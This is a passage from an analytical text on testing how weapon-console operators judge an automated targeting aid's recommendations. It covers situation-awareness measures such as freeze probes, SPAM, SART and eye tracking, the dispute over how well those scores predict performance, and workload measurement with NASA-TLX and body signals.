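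The two groups can still be compared. Suppose 80% of operators in the frozen version report the minibus, but only 50% in the uninterrupted version refuse the strike. If the groups are alike, at least 30% of operators saw the minibus and approved the strike anyway. With 20 people in each group, that 30% could plausibly be from about 2% to 58%, so a serious comparison needs more people. But the comparison gives evidence on whether awareness of the minibus affected the decision, which neither group could show alone.

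### Six objections to freeze probes

De Winter and colleagues list six problems with freeze probes. The first is that people forget while they answer. In one driving study they cite, participants forgot some of the other cars' positions during the 14 seconds it took to report them. This is hard to reconcile with Endsley's figure of five or six minutes, unless experienced pilots remember a meaningful mission better than drivers remember a set of positions. Either way, testers can ask the most important questions first.

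Another objection is that people perform differently when they resume the task after a freeze. Endsley's experiments are the main evidence against this, and ending the scenario at the freeze avoids the problem. De Winter and colleagues also object that answering questions is a separate activity from the task, so the answers reflect the operator's experience only indirectly. This objection seems less serious when the question is whether the operator knew a fact.

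The fourth objection is that people can act on information they can't report, as practised drivers do when changing gear. Endsley replies that people can retrieve such information from long-term memory, that multiple-choice answers help them do so, and that they remember more because they expect questions. De Winter and colleagues think all this needs more research, and the last reply is awkward because it implies that the test may improve the memory it measures. Still, an operator who approves a strike should arguably be able to say who is near the target, so a failure to report this matters even if the operator registered it unconsciously.

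Freezes also sample awareness only occasionally, so three in a 25-minute task may miss every important dip. This is a good objection to using SAGAT for continuous monitoring, but a weaker one to using it in a trial that places its freezes inside engagements.

The last problem, probably the most important at a console, is that people rely on their displays instead of memorizing what they show. In a planning study that de Winter and colleagues describe, SAGAT scores fell as teams moved from voice alone to video and data links, apparently because better equipment left them less to remember. A tester who relied on the scores might have chosen the worse equipment. In the truck case, an operator who forgets the 71% printed beside the red box isn't necessarily unaware of it. Must-know questions should therefore cover facts that the operator needs to have in mind when approving, and leave out figures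 they can read at a glance.

### Asking while the task continues

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), testers leave the displays on while they question the operator. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when they have a moment, and testers time the answer. Two operators might both say correctly that a minibus is behind the truck, one after 1.2 seconds and the other after 4.5. The first probably knew already, while the second had to look. Operators therefore get some credit for knowing where to find information, as they would need to on the job.

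SPAM's weakness is that operators can put off the question until things are quiet, which is when awareness is easiest. Nobody would accept a question during an eight-second engagement. Asking about the radius while the display is on also prompts the operator to look at it. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies, and that it detected expected differences in only 64% of cases. It suits long periods of watching, such as the ten minutes before the red box appears, better than the engagement itself.

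In one variant, the operator answers by looking instead of speaking. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) asked five military helicopter pilots controlling multiple drones in a simulator to look at a named drone, and timed how long their eyes took to reach it. The median was 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.80 with three. The researchers took this as a sign that pilots lose track beyond two drones, but no difference between conditions was significant, and the median with four drones was only 0.54. The eye movements were more informative than the times, because a pilot who had mixed up two drones looked first at the wrong one, often the one they had used most recently.

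QUASA, the Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness, combines true/false questions with confidence ratings. The operator reads a statement such as "There are no civilians inside the effect radius", says whether it is true, and rates how sure they are. An operator who gets 16 of 20 right (80%) but is 95% confident on average is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Confident wrong answers need the closest examination, because an operator who is 99% sure, wrongly, that the radius is clear of civilians will probably fire, while one who is only 55% sure may look again.

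QUASA is a good choice when testers want to know whether operators recognise the gaps in their own knowledge. The evidence for it is thin, though, as Moens and colleagues count six studies, of which four found that it detected expected differences. Each question also has only two possible answers, so an operator who guesses will get half of them right on average.

### Ratings by operators and observers

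The best-known self-rating scale is the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART). After a mission, operators rate how well they understood the situation, how much it demanded of their attention and how much attention they could supply. The usual score is understanding − (demand − supply). An operator who rates understanding at 15, demand at 9 and supply at 20 scores 26. If the next mission is busier and demand rises to 17, the score falls to 18, even though the operator reports understanding the situation equally well. Critics therefore complain that SART mostly tracks workload.

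A more basic problem with asking operators to rate their own awareness is that the operator who missed the minibus doesn't know they missed anything. Most studies in the review by Moens and colleagues found no significant correlation between SART and scores on factual questions, and people can rate their awareness more highly when they succeed. SART takes little effort and doesn't interrupt the trial, so it is a reasonable way to find out how aware operators *felt*. A team could compare those ratings with the factual scores to find operators who were confident and wrong.

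Observer ratings can avoid some of these problems. In the Situation Awareness Behavioral Rating System (SABARS), originally developed for infantry platoon leaders in urban operations, an expert watches and rates behaviour that suggests awareness. In the truck case, the observer might note whether the operator zoomed out to check the road or asked where the friendly patrol was. SABARS scores correlated with SAGAT scores in a study with 14 infantry participants. But an observer can't see what a quiet operator knows, and *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* warns that a version for a new task needs its own task analysis and may not predict performance as the original did. Observer ratings are most useful in field exercises where much of the relevant behaviour can be seen or heard, and least useful when the operator sits still and watches a screen.

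### Eye tracking and signals from the body

Eye tracking can show whether the operator looked at the minibus before pressing "approve", without asking a question or pausing the trial. De Winter and colleagues compared it with freeze probes. In their experiment, 86 students watched six dials and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a line. For the freeze probes, the screen went blank every 90 seconds and the students drew where the pointers had been. How often a student looked at the right dial at the right moment correlated strongly with how many crossings they caught (0.78, where 1 is perfect). The accuracy of their drawings had a correlation of only 0.20 with crossings caught.

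The comparison favoured eye tracking because the task almost required the students to look at a dial as its pointer crossed the line, while remembering where a randomly moving pointer ended up did not help them do it. They averaged 58% on the drawings, when guessing would have given 50%, but a truck with a gun on the back is much easier to remember than the position of a pointer.

In the same data, students failed to respond to 39% of crossings even when they were looking at the right dial. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that people can look at something without understanding it, and can be aware of things they haven't looked at. In a weapon trial, eye tracking is therefore most useful for identifying what an operator probably missed. An operator who never looked near the minibus probably didn't know about it if nobody mentioned it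 on the radio, but one who looked at it for half a second may or may not have realised what it was. Testers also have to allow for glasses and changing light, and calibrate the tracker for each operator.

Other researchers have tried to infer awareness from brain and body signals. Smith and colleagues fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor, including EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, and fNIRS, which uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain. They then had the participants do a 24-minute flying task with freeze probes. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, a model using all the sensors scored 0.36 for total awareness and 0.00 for comprehension. A later model using only EEG and eye tracking scored 0.48 for total awareness.

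Even these figures may be optimistic. The researchers tested the models on people whose other results had been used to build them, so the study doesn't show that the models would work on a new operator. Each awareness score was also a running average over three freezes, so a score held back for testing usually shared answers with scores used to build the model. Smith and colleagues say that the predictions may not yet be useful for acting on in real time.

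Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a similar task in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*. They found that an EEG measure of engagement predicted SAGAT scores even after controlling for workload and task performance, but fNIRS didn't correlate with awareness. The most worrying result for weapon operators is that people's SAGAT scores were about half as high when they only monitored the automation as when they did the task themselves.

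The body signals in these studies estimate a person's overall awareness. Like the 90% average, they can't show that the operator missed the minibus. They might eventually help testers find moments when an operator's attention lapsed, which the testers could then examine on the recording.

### Live fire

Testers cannot freeze a missile in flight or blank the screen of an operator who is controlling a real weapon. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* suggests taking some participants out of the live test for a simulated excursion of less than a day, where testers can pause the mission and ask questions. The live test shows how the weapon and crew perform, while the excursion shows what operators know in similar engagements. The scenarios, time limits and version of the aid need to match those in the live test, or the awareness scores will apply to a different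 job.

During the live test, a staff officer on the radio can ask questions that would be normal in service, such as what else is on the road. The same paper proposes scoring "essential elements of information", the facts about the enemy and surroundings that commanders tell their units to report. Testers would measure what share of the known facts the operators reported, how accurately and how fast. Nobody has validated this method yet, and a missing report is ambiguous because the operator may have seen a minibus but been too busy to mention it. If commanders wouldn't require such reports in service, requiring them in the trial makes operators more attentive than they would normally be.

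Otherwise, testers have to question the operator afterwards. Fracker distinguishes the momentary awareness of a general on the battlefield from the reflective awareness of an armchair general with time to think, and a debriefing can easily measure the reflective kind instead. Testers should ask short factual questions as soon as it is safe, before the operator sees a replay or learns what the weapon hit.

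Mansikka and colleagues developed a fuller debriefing method for both simulated and live missions, and tried it out in simulators. Thirty-nine F/A-18 pilots flew in 15 teams of four against computer-controlled enemies. To make it harder for teams to build a shared picture, the researchers restricted the data link in some missions and switched it off in others. Afterwards, an instructor replayed each mission, paused at critical moments and questioned the pilots about what they had perceived, understood and expected. For each fact, a pilot scored 1 at each of these three levels if their awareness was good enough for a well-informed decision and 0 if it wasn't, so a team could score from 0 to 4 at each level. The instructors covered 73 facts per debriefing on average, in under an hour.

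The average team score fell from 3.54 with the full data link to 2.58 with the restricted one and 1.72 without it, while average losses rose from 0.40 aircraft to 0.97. The method clearly detected a large change in conditions. But the instructor scored the pilots' awareness while reviewing what had happened, and it's easy to conclude that a pilot who was shot down hadn't been aware of the threat. The pilots could also replay the mission to help them remember, which may have improved their answers. Without the data link, every team scored zero for anticipation. It seems unlikely that no pilot in 15 teams correctly anticipated anything, so the zeros may reflect the questions or the scoring more than the pilots' awareness.

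A weapon trial could reduce these problems by having operators write down their answers before the replay and by giving those answers to a scorer who doesn't know how the engagement ended. It should also keep each operator's score, because a team score of 3 out of 4 for knowing about a civilian aircraft doesn't show whether the pilot who fires is the one who didn't know.

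## Judging what a situation awareness score predicts

Suppose a new display raises operators' average SAGAT score from 60% to 80%. Whether they will also make fewer mistakes depends on how closely awareness and performance are related, and researchers working from largely the same papers have reached quite different conclusions about that.

Researchers measure the relationship between awareness scores and performance as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, performance rises exactly in step with awareness. At 0, awareness scores don't help predict performance. A negative correlation means people with higher awareness scores tend to perform worse.

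### Two averages from the same papers

In a 2021 review, Endsley reported mean correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Psychologists usually call a correlation of 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, so these are fairly strong.

Endsley's averages depend heavily on which correlations she included. Most papers report several, and a trial of the truck console, for instance, might compare awareness with wrongful strikes, missed targets and decision time. Endsley averaged only the positive correlations that were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one so high less than 5% of the time, or marginally significant (less than 10%). She also scored each paper on whether awareness predicted performance. A paper with one significant correlation earned the full score, however many correlations it reported.

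Endsley's reason was that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". That is sensible, since knowing where the friendly patrol is shouldn't affect how quickly an operator spots a truck. But she didn't decide in advance which pairs of SA and performance measures were relevant. She treated a pair as relevant if its correlation was significant, so a non-significant correlation could hardly count as evidence against a link.

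Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, tested how much the significance filter mattered. Most of them worked for the US Army's research laboratory. They re-examined the 46 papers on Endsley's list, found 38 usable, and extracted 241 correlations. The filter excluded 124 of these, or 51%. When they included all 241, the mean correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

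A filter like this raises the average correlation, especially when studies are small. The median study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be marginally significant. The average of filtered results from studies of that size therefore can't be lower than about 0.27, whatever the true correlation is. If every study had 24 participants and the true correlation were 0.29 in each, the results that passed the filter would average about 0.42.

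Scoring papers by their best result causes a similar problem. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding it significant. A paper that tests three such correlations, the median number, has a 79% chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent (1 − 0.59³). Even if awareness had no connection with performance, a paper with ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Bakdash and colleagues say Endsley scored SAGAT's ability to detect expected differences in the same way, so testers should be cautious about the 85.5% success rate that Moens and colleagues took from her review.

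The figure of 0.29 has its own problems. Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed Endsley's list without searching for other papers. Ten of the papers had treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. The mean also excludes another 139 results, from 14 papers, because the original researchers published no usable numbers for them, often mentioning only that they weren't significant. Including these results would probably have lowered the mean further.

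### Endsley's reply and the larger reviews

Endsley's reply was part of a wider argument about whether human factors is in decline. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, had called the field's terminology "hardly predictive-valid". Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, answered that Bakdash's group had ignored how particular aspects of awareness should logically affect particular aspects of performance. Endsley and Sasangohar restated the original results, in which 89% of studies with objective measures found that awareness predicted performance, with a mean correlation of 0.46.

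The reply is right that averaging in irrelevant pairs makes the link look weaker than it is for the relevant ones, but it doesn't justify using significance to identify which pairs are relevant. It would be fairer to ask people who know the job, and haven't seen the results, which awareness questions should predict which performance measures. Reviewers could then average all the correlations for those pairs, significant or not. If Endsley is right, the average should be well above 0.29.

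Larger reviews have produced similar or slightly lower averages. An early version of *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) found a mean of 0.24 across 492 correlations from 38 papers. The final version, from 2022, covered ten measures of awareness and found a mean of 0.26 across 678 correlations from 77 papers. Bakdash and his co-authors put the plausible range for individual correlations at −0.15 to 0.60, and concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

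A newer review, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), by Yuan, Zhao and Jia, combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and also found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance.

De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, accept the correlation of 0.26 and think it might approach 0.50 in ideal conditions, such as experiments with many repeated trials. But they add that almost any self-rating, including of workload or self-confidence, correlates with performance at between 0.2 and 0.5. They also say it doesn't seem to matter whether researchers use SAGAT or a single self-rating question, which is probably too sweeping. According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, the 2022 review found that SART, the popular self-rating scale, predicted performance only weakly, and that a self-rating scale for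 infantry missions didn't predict it at all.

### What a correlation of 0.26 means for one weapon

Squaring the correlation between awareness scores and performance gives the share of the variation in performance that the scores can account for. For a correlation of 0.26, this is about 7%. The other 93% reflects other differences between operators and engagements, including skill and luck, as well as measurement error.

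The last column of the table below shows how often the operator with the higher awareness score would also be the better performer if a tester picked two operators at random. It assumes that awareness and performance scores both follow a bell curve. Choosing the better performer by coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

| Correlation | Source | Share of variation | Higher scorer also performs better |
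|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | Low end of the 2022 range | 2% | 45% |
| 0.26 | Mean in the 2022 review | 7% | 58% |
| 0.29 | Endsley's papers, unfiltered | 8% | 59% |
| 0.46 | Endsley's papers, filtered | 21% | 65% |
| 0.60 | High end of the 2022 range | 36% | 70% |

Even if Endsley's average is right, awareness scores leave 79% of the variation in performance unexplained. Neither average would let a tester predict with much confidence which operators will do well, although the dispute matters a good deal for theories of situation awareness.

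The range matters more than the average to someone testing a particular weapon, because an average across many tasks and measures can't show how well awareness predicts performance at their console. Awareness might be among the best predictors at one console, while at another, better-informed operators might appear to do slightly worse. The second result could occur if the testers score performance by speed, because an operator who checks the road for civilians will know more and take longer than one who doesn't.

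Most trials have too few operators to establish how well their own awareness scores predict performance. If a trial with 24 operators found a correlation of 0.26, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.16 to 0.60, which is almost the same as the range across the whole literature. A trial would need about 115 operators to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.26. An office that wants to claim its display reduces mistakes should therefore count the mistakes made with the old and new displays, and use the awareness scores to help explain any difference.

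### Why a useful measure can predict poorly

A total score may include many facts that don't affect the decision. Suppose a SAGAT test has ten equally difficult questions with independent answers, and operators make the right decision if and only if they know who is near the truck. The question about who is near the truck then predicts the decision perfectly, but the total score's correlation with the decision is only 0.32 (1 divided by the square root of 10), because the other nine questions add only noise. A researcher who looked only at totals might conclude that awareness has little effect, even though the decision depends entirely on knowing who is near the truck.

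Imprecise measurement also makes real relationships look weaker. A few questions at two or three freezes give a rough estimate of what an operator knows, and a few engagements give a rough estimate of how well they perform. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't random error. If both scores have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.52 will appear, on average, as 0.26. This may be why de Winter and Eisma expect higher correlations from experiments with many repetitions. Having few participants, by contrast, makes results vary more from study to study, so one group of 24 might produce a correlation of 0.5 and the next group 0, but it doesn't lower the average of many studies much.

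Outcomes also depend partly on luck. Two operators might each fail to notice a minibus behind the truck and approve the strike, but only one minibus turns off the road before the weapon lands. If testers score performance by whether civilians are hurt, these operators get opposite scores for the same awareness and the same decision. Testers can remove much of this luck by scoring each decision against what the operator could have known at the time.

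Finally, well-informed operators sometimes decide badly. They may see the minibus but forget the rule about civilians, or think the truck too dangerous to let go. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept but distinguishes awareness from decision, choice and action. If awareness and decisions are separate, a modest correlation between them is not very surprising, and a weak one is not by itself a reason to stop asking operators what they know. A tester may need to know accurately whether operators were aware of the minibus, even if the answer doesn't predict what they did next.

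### Good performance without judgment

Even a much higher correlation wouldn't show that operators exercise judgment, because people can perform well without it. Suppose the aid makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 970 are right. One operator approves all of them without looking at the road and is right 970 times. Another checks every case, catches 20 of the 30 errors, and wrongly rejects 20 of the good recommendations. This operator is also right 970 times, so the two get the same performance score.

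Automation can improve performance while reducing situation awareness. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack effect, a finding from an earlier meta-analysis. According to this finding, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works properly, but performance suffers more when it fails, because operators have lost situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning had reported results from a process-control simulation that they believed contradicted this. Wickens and colleagues reply that weaknesses in the simulation and its measures limit that conclusion. If the lumberjack effect applies to weapon consoles, operators could perform very well in a trial where the automation is nearly always right, yet be poorly prepared for its errors.

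A correlation can also come from a shared cause. Operators who have spent longer on similar consoles may both answer more questions correctly and make better decisions. The two scores would then rise together even if the knowledge tested played no part in the decisions.

Planted errors give testers a more relevant comparison, since operators who follow the aid will get these cases wrong. If operators who know about the minibus refuse the strike much more often than otherwise similar operators who don't, awareness of the minibus probably affects the decision. Averaging planted errors with hundreds of correct recommendations would hide most of that difference.

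### What low and high scores show

A low score on a decisive question is fairly strong evidence that the operator's decision was poorly informed. An operator who approves a strike without knowing whether civilians are inside the weapon's effect radius can't have weighed that fact against the rules. This holds even when the radius is empty and the strike is lawful, because the operator was right by luck. The conclusion assumes that the question was clear and came before the operator could forget the answer.

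The score therefore sets an upper limit on how often operators could have exercised judgment. Suppose 12 of 20 operators know about the minibus when the simulation freezes. If a similar group gets the same case without a freeze, at most about 60% of them could take the minibus into account when deciding whether to approve the strike. With only 20 operators, the true limit could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, but even at 81% it would be hard to defend a claim that nearly all of them considered the danger to civilians.

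The conclusion is weaker for operators who refuse. An operator who refuses because they can't tell whether the radius is clear has responded sensibly to a gap in their knowledge. Testers should ask operators what they believe and whether they are unsure, to avoid treating this operator like one who wrongly thinks the road is empty.

A high score doesn't show that operators will use what they know when they make a decision. If all 20 operators know about the minibus, anywhere from none to all of them might let it affect their decision. Running paired scenarios, with and without the minibus, can help testers find out whether it does.

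## Measuring workload

An operator may know that a minibus is behind the truck and still approve the strike because they had eight seconds to decide while also answering the radio and watching five other feeds. Testers measure workload partly to find out how likely such errors are. They can't rely on results alone, because people can maintain their performance for a while by trying harder. In a short trial, operators could make equally good decisions on two consoles even though one leaves them no spare capacity.

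The most popular measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA developed in the 1980s. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes the research behind it, which included 16 experiments ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation.

### The six scales and the score

After a task, the operator marks a point on each of six lines, and testers convert the marks into ratings from 0 to 100. The ratings below come from an invented operator at the truck console.

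| Scale | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, searching and deciding the task took | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance | How well they think they did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
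| Effort | How hard they had to work to do that well | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed they felt | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Total | | 300 | 15 | 990 |

The unweighted score, often called Raw TLX, is the average of the six ratings: 300 ÷ 6 = 50.

For the weighted score, the operator also compares the six scales in pairs, 15 in all, and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picks it, from 0 to 5. This operator chose time pressure in all five of its pairs and never chose physical demand. The weighted score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66.

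The performance scale causes mistakes because good is on the left and poor is on the right. NASA warned in its instructions that this order "has been confusing for some people". If an operator who thought they had done fairly well marked 70 instead of 30, their unweighted score would rise from 50 to 57.

Operators can give ratings during a task, after each part of it, or at the end. They should practise with the scales first. They need to do the paired comparisons only once for each distinct kind of task, after they have had some experience of it. Several versions of the approval task could share a set of weights, but a task such as watching an empty road for two hours would probably need its own set.

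### Comparing trials that scored it differently

The two scores in the example differ by 16 points although they come from the same ratings. If last year's trial gave a weighted score of 66 for the old console and this year's gave an unweighted 50 for the new one, the office could claim a large fall in workload that never happened. The gap can be as wide as 30 points, but it is usually smaller. *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) analysed ratings from 716 simulator missions by 20 F/A-18 pilots, who weighted the scales by a different method from the one in the example. The average score was 43.2 unweighted and 47.0 weighted.

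Weights also make operators harder to compare. A second operator who gave the same six ratings but had weights of 3, 1, 2, 4, 3 and 2 would score 52 instead of 66.

It isn't clear that the weights are worth this trouble. NASA introduced them to reduce differences between raters. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Nygren which found that the reduction came simply from averaging several scales, and it describes the unweighted version as the one researchers now recommend. MeasuringU, a user-research firm, reports that unweighted scores were more sensitive in some studies and less sensitive in others. According to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), leaving out the weights is the most common change researchers make to the procedure. A score reported only as "NASA-TLX: 50" may therefore be weighted or unweighted.

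Mansikka and Virtanen also suggest using only three scales (mental demand, temporal demand and frustration) when time is short. The three-scale average had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the unweighted six-scale score, though some correlation is expected because the three ratings make up half of that score. The short version also produced higher scores. The pilots averaged about 52 on the three scales and 43 on all six, largely because they rated physical demand at only 14. A team could reasonably drop physical demand for a seated operator, but it couldn't then compare its scores with six-scale results.

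The safest policy is to collect all six ratings, use the unweighted average and publish each rating separately, so that readers can calculate whichever version they need. The separate ratings are also more useful to designers than the average. If operators rate temporal demand at 80, the cause is probably the time limit or the number of feeds, and a clearer map might do little about either.

### Shorter ratings and secondary tasks

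British researchers developed the Bedford scale with test pilots. The operator answers up to three yes-or-no questions about whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without reduction. The answers narrow the choice to a few ratings on a scale from 1 (insignificant workload) to 10 (task abandoned). Most of the ten descriptions concern spare capacity, which suits a weapon trial because testers want to know whether the operator had any attention left for the road. Cain, in *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature*, finds that such scales are easy to understand and that users generally accept them. But a Bedford rating doesn't show whether time pressure, hard thinking or a badly designed menu caused the load.

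Instantaneous self-assessment (ISA) is even quicker. When prompted, the operator rates their workload by pressing a button from 1 to 5. AETHER's *Cognitive Workload*, a guide from a software project, labels 1 as under-utilised, 3 as comfortable and 5 as fully stretched. Repeated prompts give a profile of workload across the whole mission. But like random freezes, the prompts would miss most eight-second engagements, and a prompt during an engagement would distract the operator at a critical moment.

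A secondary task measures operators' spare capacity without asking them to rate it. Suppose operators have to acknowledge their call sign on the radio. If they take 1.5 seconds when the road is empty and 5 seconds when a red box is on the screen, the engagement probably leaves them little spare capacity. Cain reports that the best secondary tasks are low-priority duties already part of the job, because artificial ones can distort the main task and may be dangerous in live operations. The time an operator takes to accept a waiting SPAM question can also indicate spare capacity.

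Even a natural secondary task can interfere with the main task. Some operators will answer the radio first and neglect the road, so the measurement itself may cause a wrongful approval. Testers should run some of the same engagements without the secondary task. The choice of task also matters because people seem to have partly separate capacities for seeing and hearing, so an operator whose eyes are fully occupied may still answer the radio promptly.

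### Heart, pupil and brain measures

Unlike ratings, body signals can be recorded continuously and don't depend on the operator's memory or candour. Their main weakness is that many things besides workload affect them. Cain stresses that testers need a baseline for each operator, because resting values vary between people and from day to day.

- **Heart.** A chest strap is cheap and soldiers can wear one in the field. Heart rate also responds to fear and movement, though, and eight seconds at 75 beats a minute contain only ten beats, too few for the usual measures of how much the rhythm varies. Heart measures suit a long watch better than a single engagement.
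- **Pupil.** Pupils widen within a second or two when people think hard, which is fast enough for an engagement. They respond even more to light, so a switch from a dark road to a bright map can hide the effect.
- **Brain.** EEG is fast too, but speech and head movement disturb it. Blood-oxygen measures such as fNIRS lag by several seconds. Both need equipment that few armed forces would accept in a live trial.

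The direction in which a body signal changes isn't always predictable either. Researchers usually treat a steadier heartbeat and more beta activity (fast brain waves) as signs of high workload. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) describes studies in which harder tasks had the opposite effects. Before using a body signal, a team should check at its own console that the signal changes as expected when operators have more to do.

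### How much is too much

No NASA-TLX score marks the point at which workload becomes unacceptable. *In search of the redline* (Young, 2021) calls the limits of overload and underload "elusive". Babaei and colleagues report two attempts to establish normal scores. Hertzum found an average of 42 across 556 papers. Grier collected 1,173 scores from 237 papers, ranging from about 6 to 88.5. In two of Grier's samples, people who only had to wait still scored 12.0 and 14.8.

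These figures show how a score compares with those in other studies, but not whether the workload is safe. The F/A-18 pilots' average of 43.2 in simulated air combat is almost the same as Hertzum's average for all kinds of tasks. This may be because air combat is no harder for a trained pilot than an average experiment is for its participants, but it seems at least as likely that people judge workload against what they are used to.

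Some guides give a cutoff anyway. AETHER's guide treats scores from 60 to 100 as near or beyond capacity. The truck operator would score above 60 with weights and well below it without them, which is a good reason not to put a cutoff from a guide into a test plan.

A team could look for its own workload limit by giving operators one, three and then six feeds, with similar planted errors each time, and finding the rating above which they start to miss more errors. For SWAT, an older workload questionnaire, researchers put the limit at 40 out of 100, give or take 10, and a later experiment with an air-to-ground combat task produced an estimate in that range. Such a limit applies only to the questionnaire and type of task used to find it.

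Researchers also disagree about whether testers may do arithmetic on the ratings at all. A score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean a third more workload than 60, because the steps on the scale may not be equal. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as load increases. In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) argue against such arithmetic. Cain advises repeating the analysis with statistics that use only the order of the ratings. If the new console has lower workload in both analyses, the dispute doesn't matter much for that trial.

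### Soldiers' reasons to report less strain

Operators may understate their workload if they expect their commander to read the ratings, want to look capable in front of their crew, or want to help a weapon they like into service. Those who dislike the console may overstate it. Testers can reduce these biases by collecting ratings in private, keeping individual ratings from the chain of command, and telling operators that the trial is testing the console rather than them.

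These measures won't entirely remove bias in workload ratings. When soldiers have more reason to hide strain than to exaggerate it, a high rating is more convincing than a low one. A secondary task, such as answering radio calls, is a useful check. An operator who reports a comfortable 3 but missed four calls in a row was probably busier than they admit.

### When measures of workload disagree

Ratings, heartbeats and brain activity may not all reflect the same underlying workload. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber, 2014) tested whether people who scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, as they should if the measures shared a single cause. In a simulation of unmanned vehicles, 150 people looked for threats, changes in a scene, or both. Several measures responded to the harder scenarios,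 but the measures formed separate groups, each tied to one kind of response, such as the heart's or the brain's, and no general workload factor emerged. The researchers advise caution in assessing any individual operator.

Workload ratings are also inconsistently related to performance. Matthews and colleagues list ten results from attention-demanding tasks, and higher NASA-TLX scores went with significantly worse performance in only four of them. In a simulated surveillance mission with an unmanned ground vehicle, the correlation between NASA-TLX scores and performance was −0.23 for spotting changes and −0.02 for identifying threats.

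Babaei and colleagues ran their own test, in which 98 people typed sentences using only the space bar. The hard version moved twice as fast, and people needed about twice as many steps per letter (11.8 against 5.6). Yet the average workload score was 48 for the hard version and 52 for the easy one, which wasn't a significant difference. This is worrying, but each person tried only one speed and so had nothing to compare it with. The questionnaire would have a better chance of detecting a difference in workload in a weapon trial where the same operators use both consoles, half of them starting with the old one.

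Defenders of the scales reasonably reply that a weak link with performance is partly to be expected, since operators work harder to keep their results up, and on a very easy task extra effort makes no difference. Matthews and colleagues criticise the scales but still call them "undeniably useful" for detecting dangerous levels of demand and comparing displays. They also think that measures may agree better when researchers follow the same person over time instead of comparing different people. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* defends the scales more radically, arguing that concepts like workload don't have to correspond to anything real as long as they help to predict.

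On that view, a trial team has to show that its ratings predict an outcome it cares about, such as whether operators miss planted errors. The threat-detection result is a reason not to assume that they do. The team should also choose its main measure in advance, because each extra measure adds another chance of a significant result by luck.

### Tying workload to one engagement

If testers could measure workload directly, second by second, they might find that it was 20 while the operator watched the road and 95 during engagements. In a two-hour mission with ten eight-second engagements, the average would be 20.8, compared with 20 if there were no engagements. A measure that averages over the mission would therefore barely reflect the only moments when the operator decided whether to use force.

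People don't average their experience so neatly. Babaei and colleagues describe a theory in which a rating given afterwards reflects some mixture of the peak, the average and the total load, in unknown proportions. A moderate score for the mission could thus hide overload at every approval. To avoid this, the team can tie its measurements to the engagement:

1. Put the console log, the screen recording and any body sensors on the same clock. When a decision takes three seconds, a two-second error could assign the load from a radio call to the wrong side of the approval.
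2. Choose the period to measure before the trial, such as from five seconds before the red box until the operator approves or refuses. The lead-in matters because load can carry over from earlier events. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, found in experiments with 120 people that workload stayed higher for a time after a task switched between manual and automatic control.
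3. Record the same operator at the same screen during a quiet period, and report the change from that baseline.
4. Ask for one Bedford or ISA rating of "the moment you decided" as soon as the engagement ends. Do this after a random selection of approvals and refusals, so that the question doesn't hint that something went wrong.
5. After the mission, replay the recording up to the decision, stop it there and collect the six NASA-TLX ratings for those few seconds. NASA cites two simulator studies in which ratings from a replay agreed closely with ratings given at the time, although this may not hold for such short periods.

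As with factual questions, the operator should rate their workload before learning what the weapon hit. Suppose the truck operator hears that civilians died, and changes their performance rating from 30 to 90 and their frustration rating from 50 to 90. Their unweighted score rises from 50 to 67, although their workload at the moment of approval was the same.

None of these steps requires testers to stop the mission, so the method also works in live fire if someone waits for a safe moment to ask the question.

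### What workload shows about judgment

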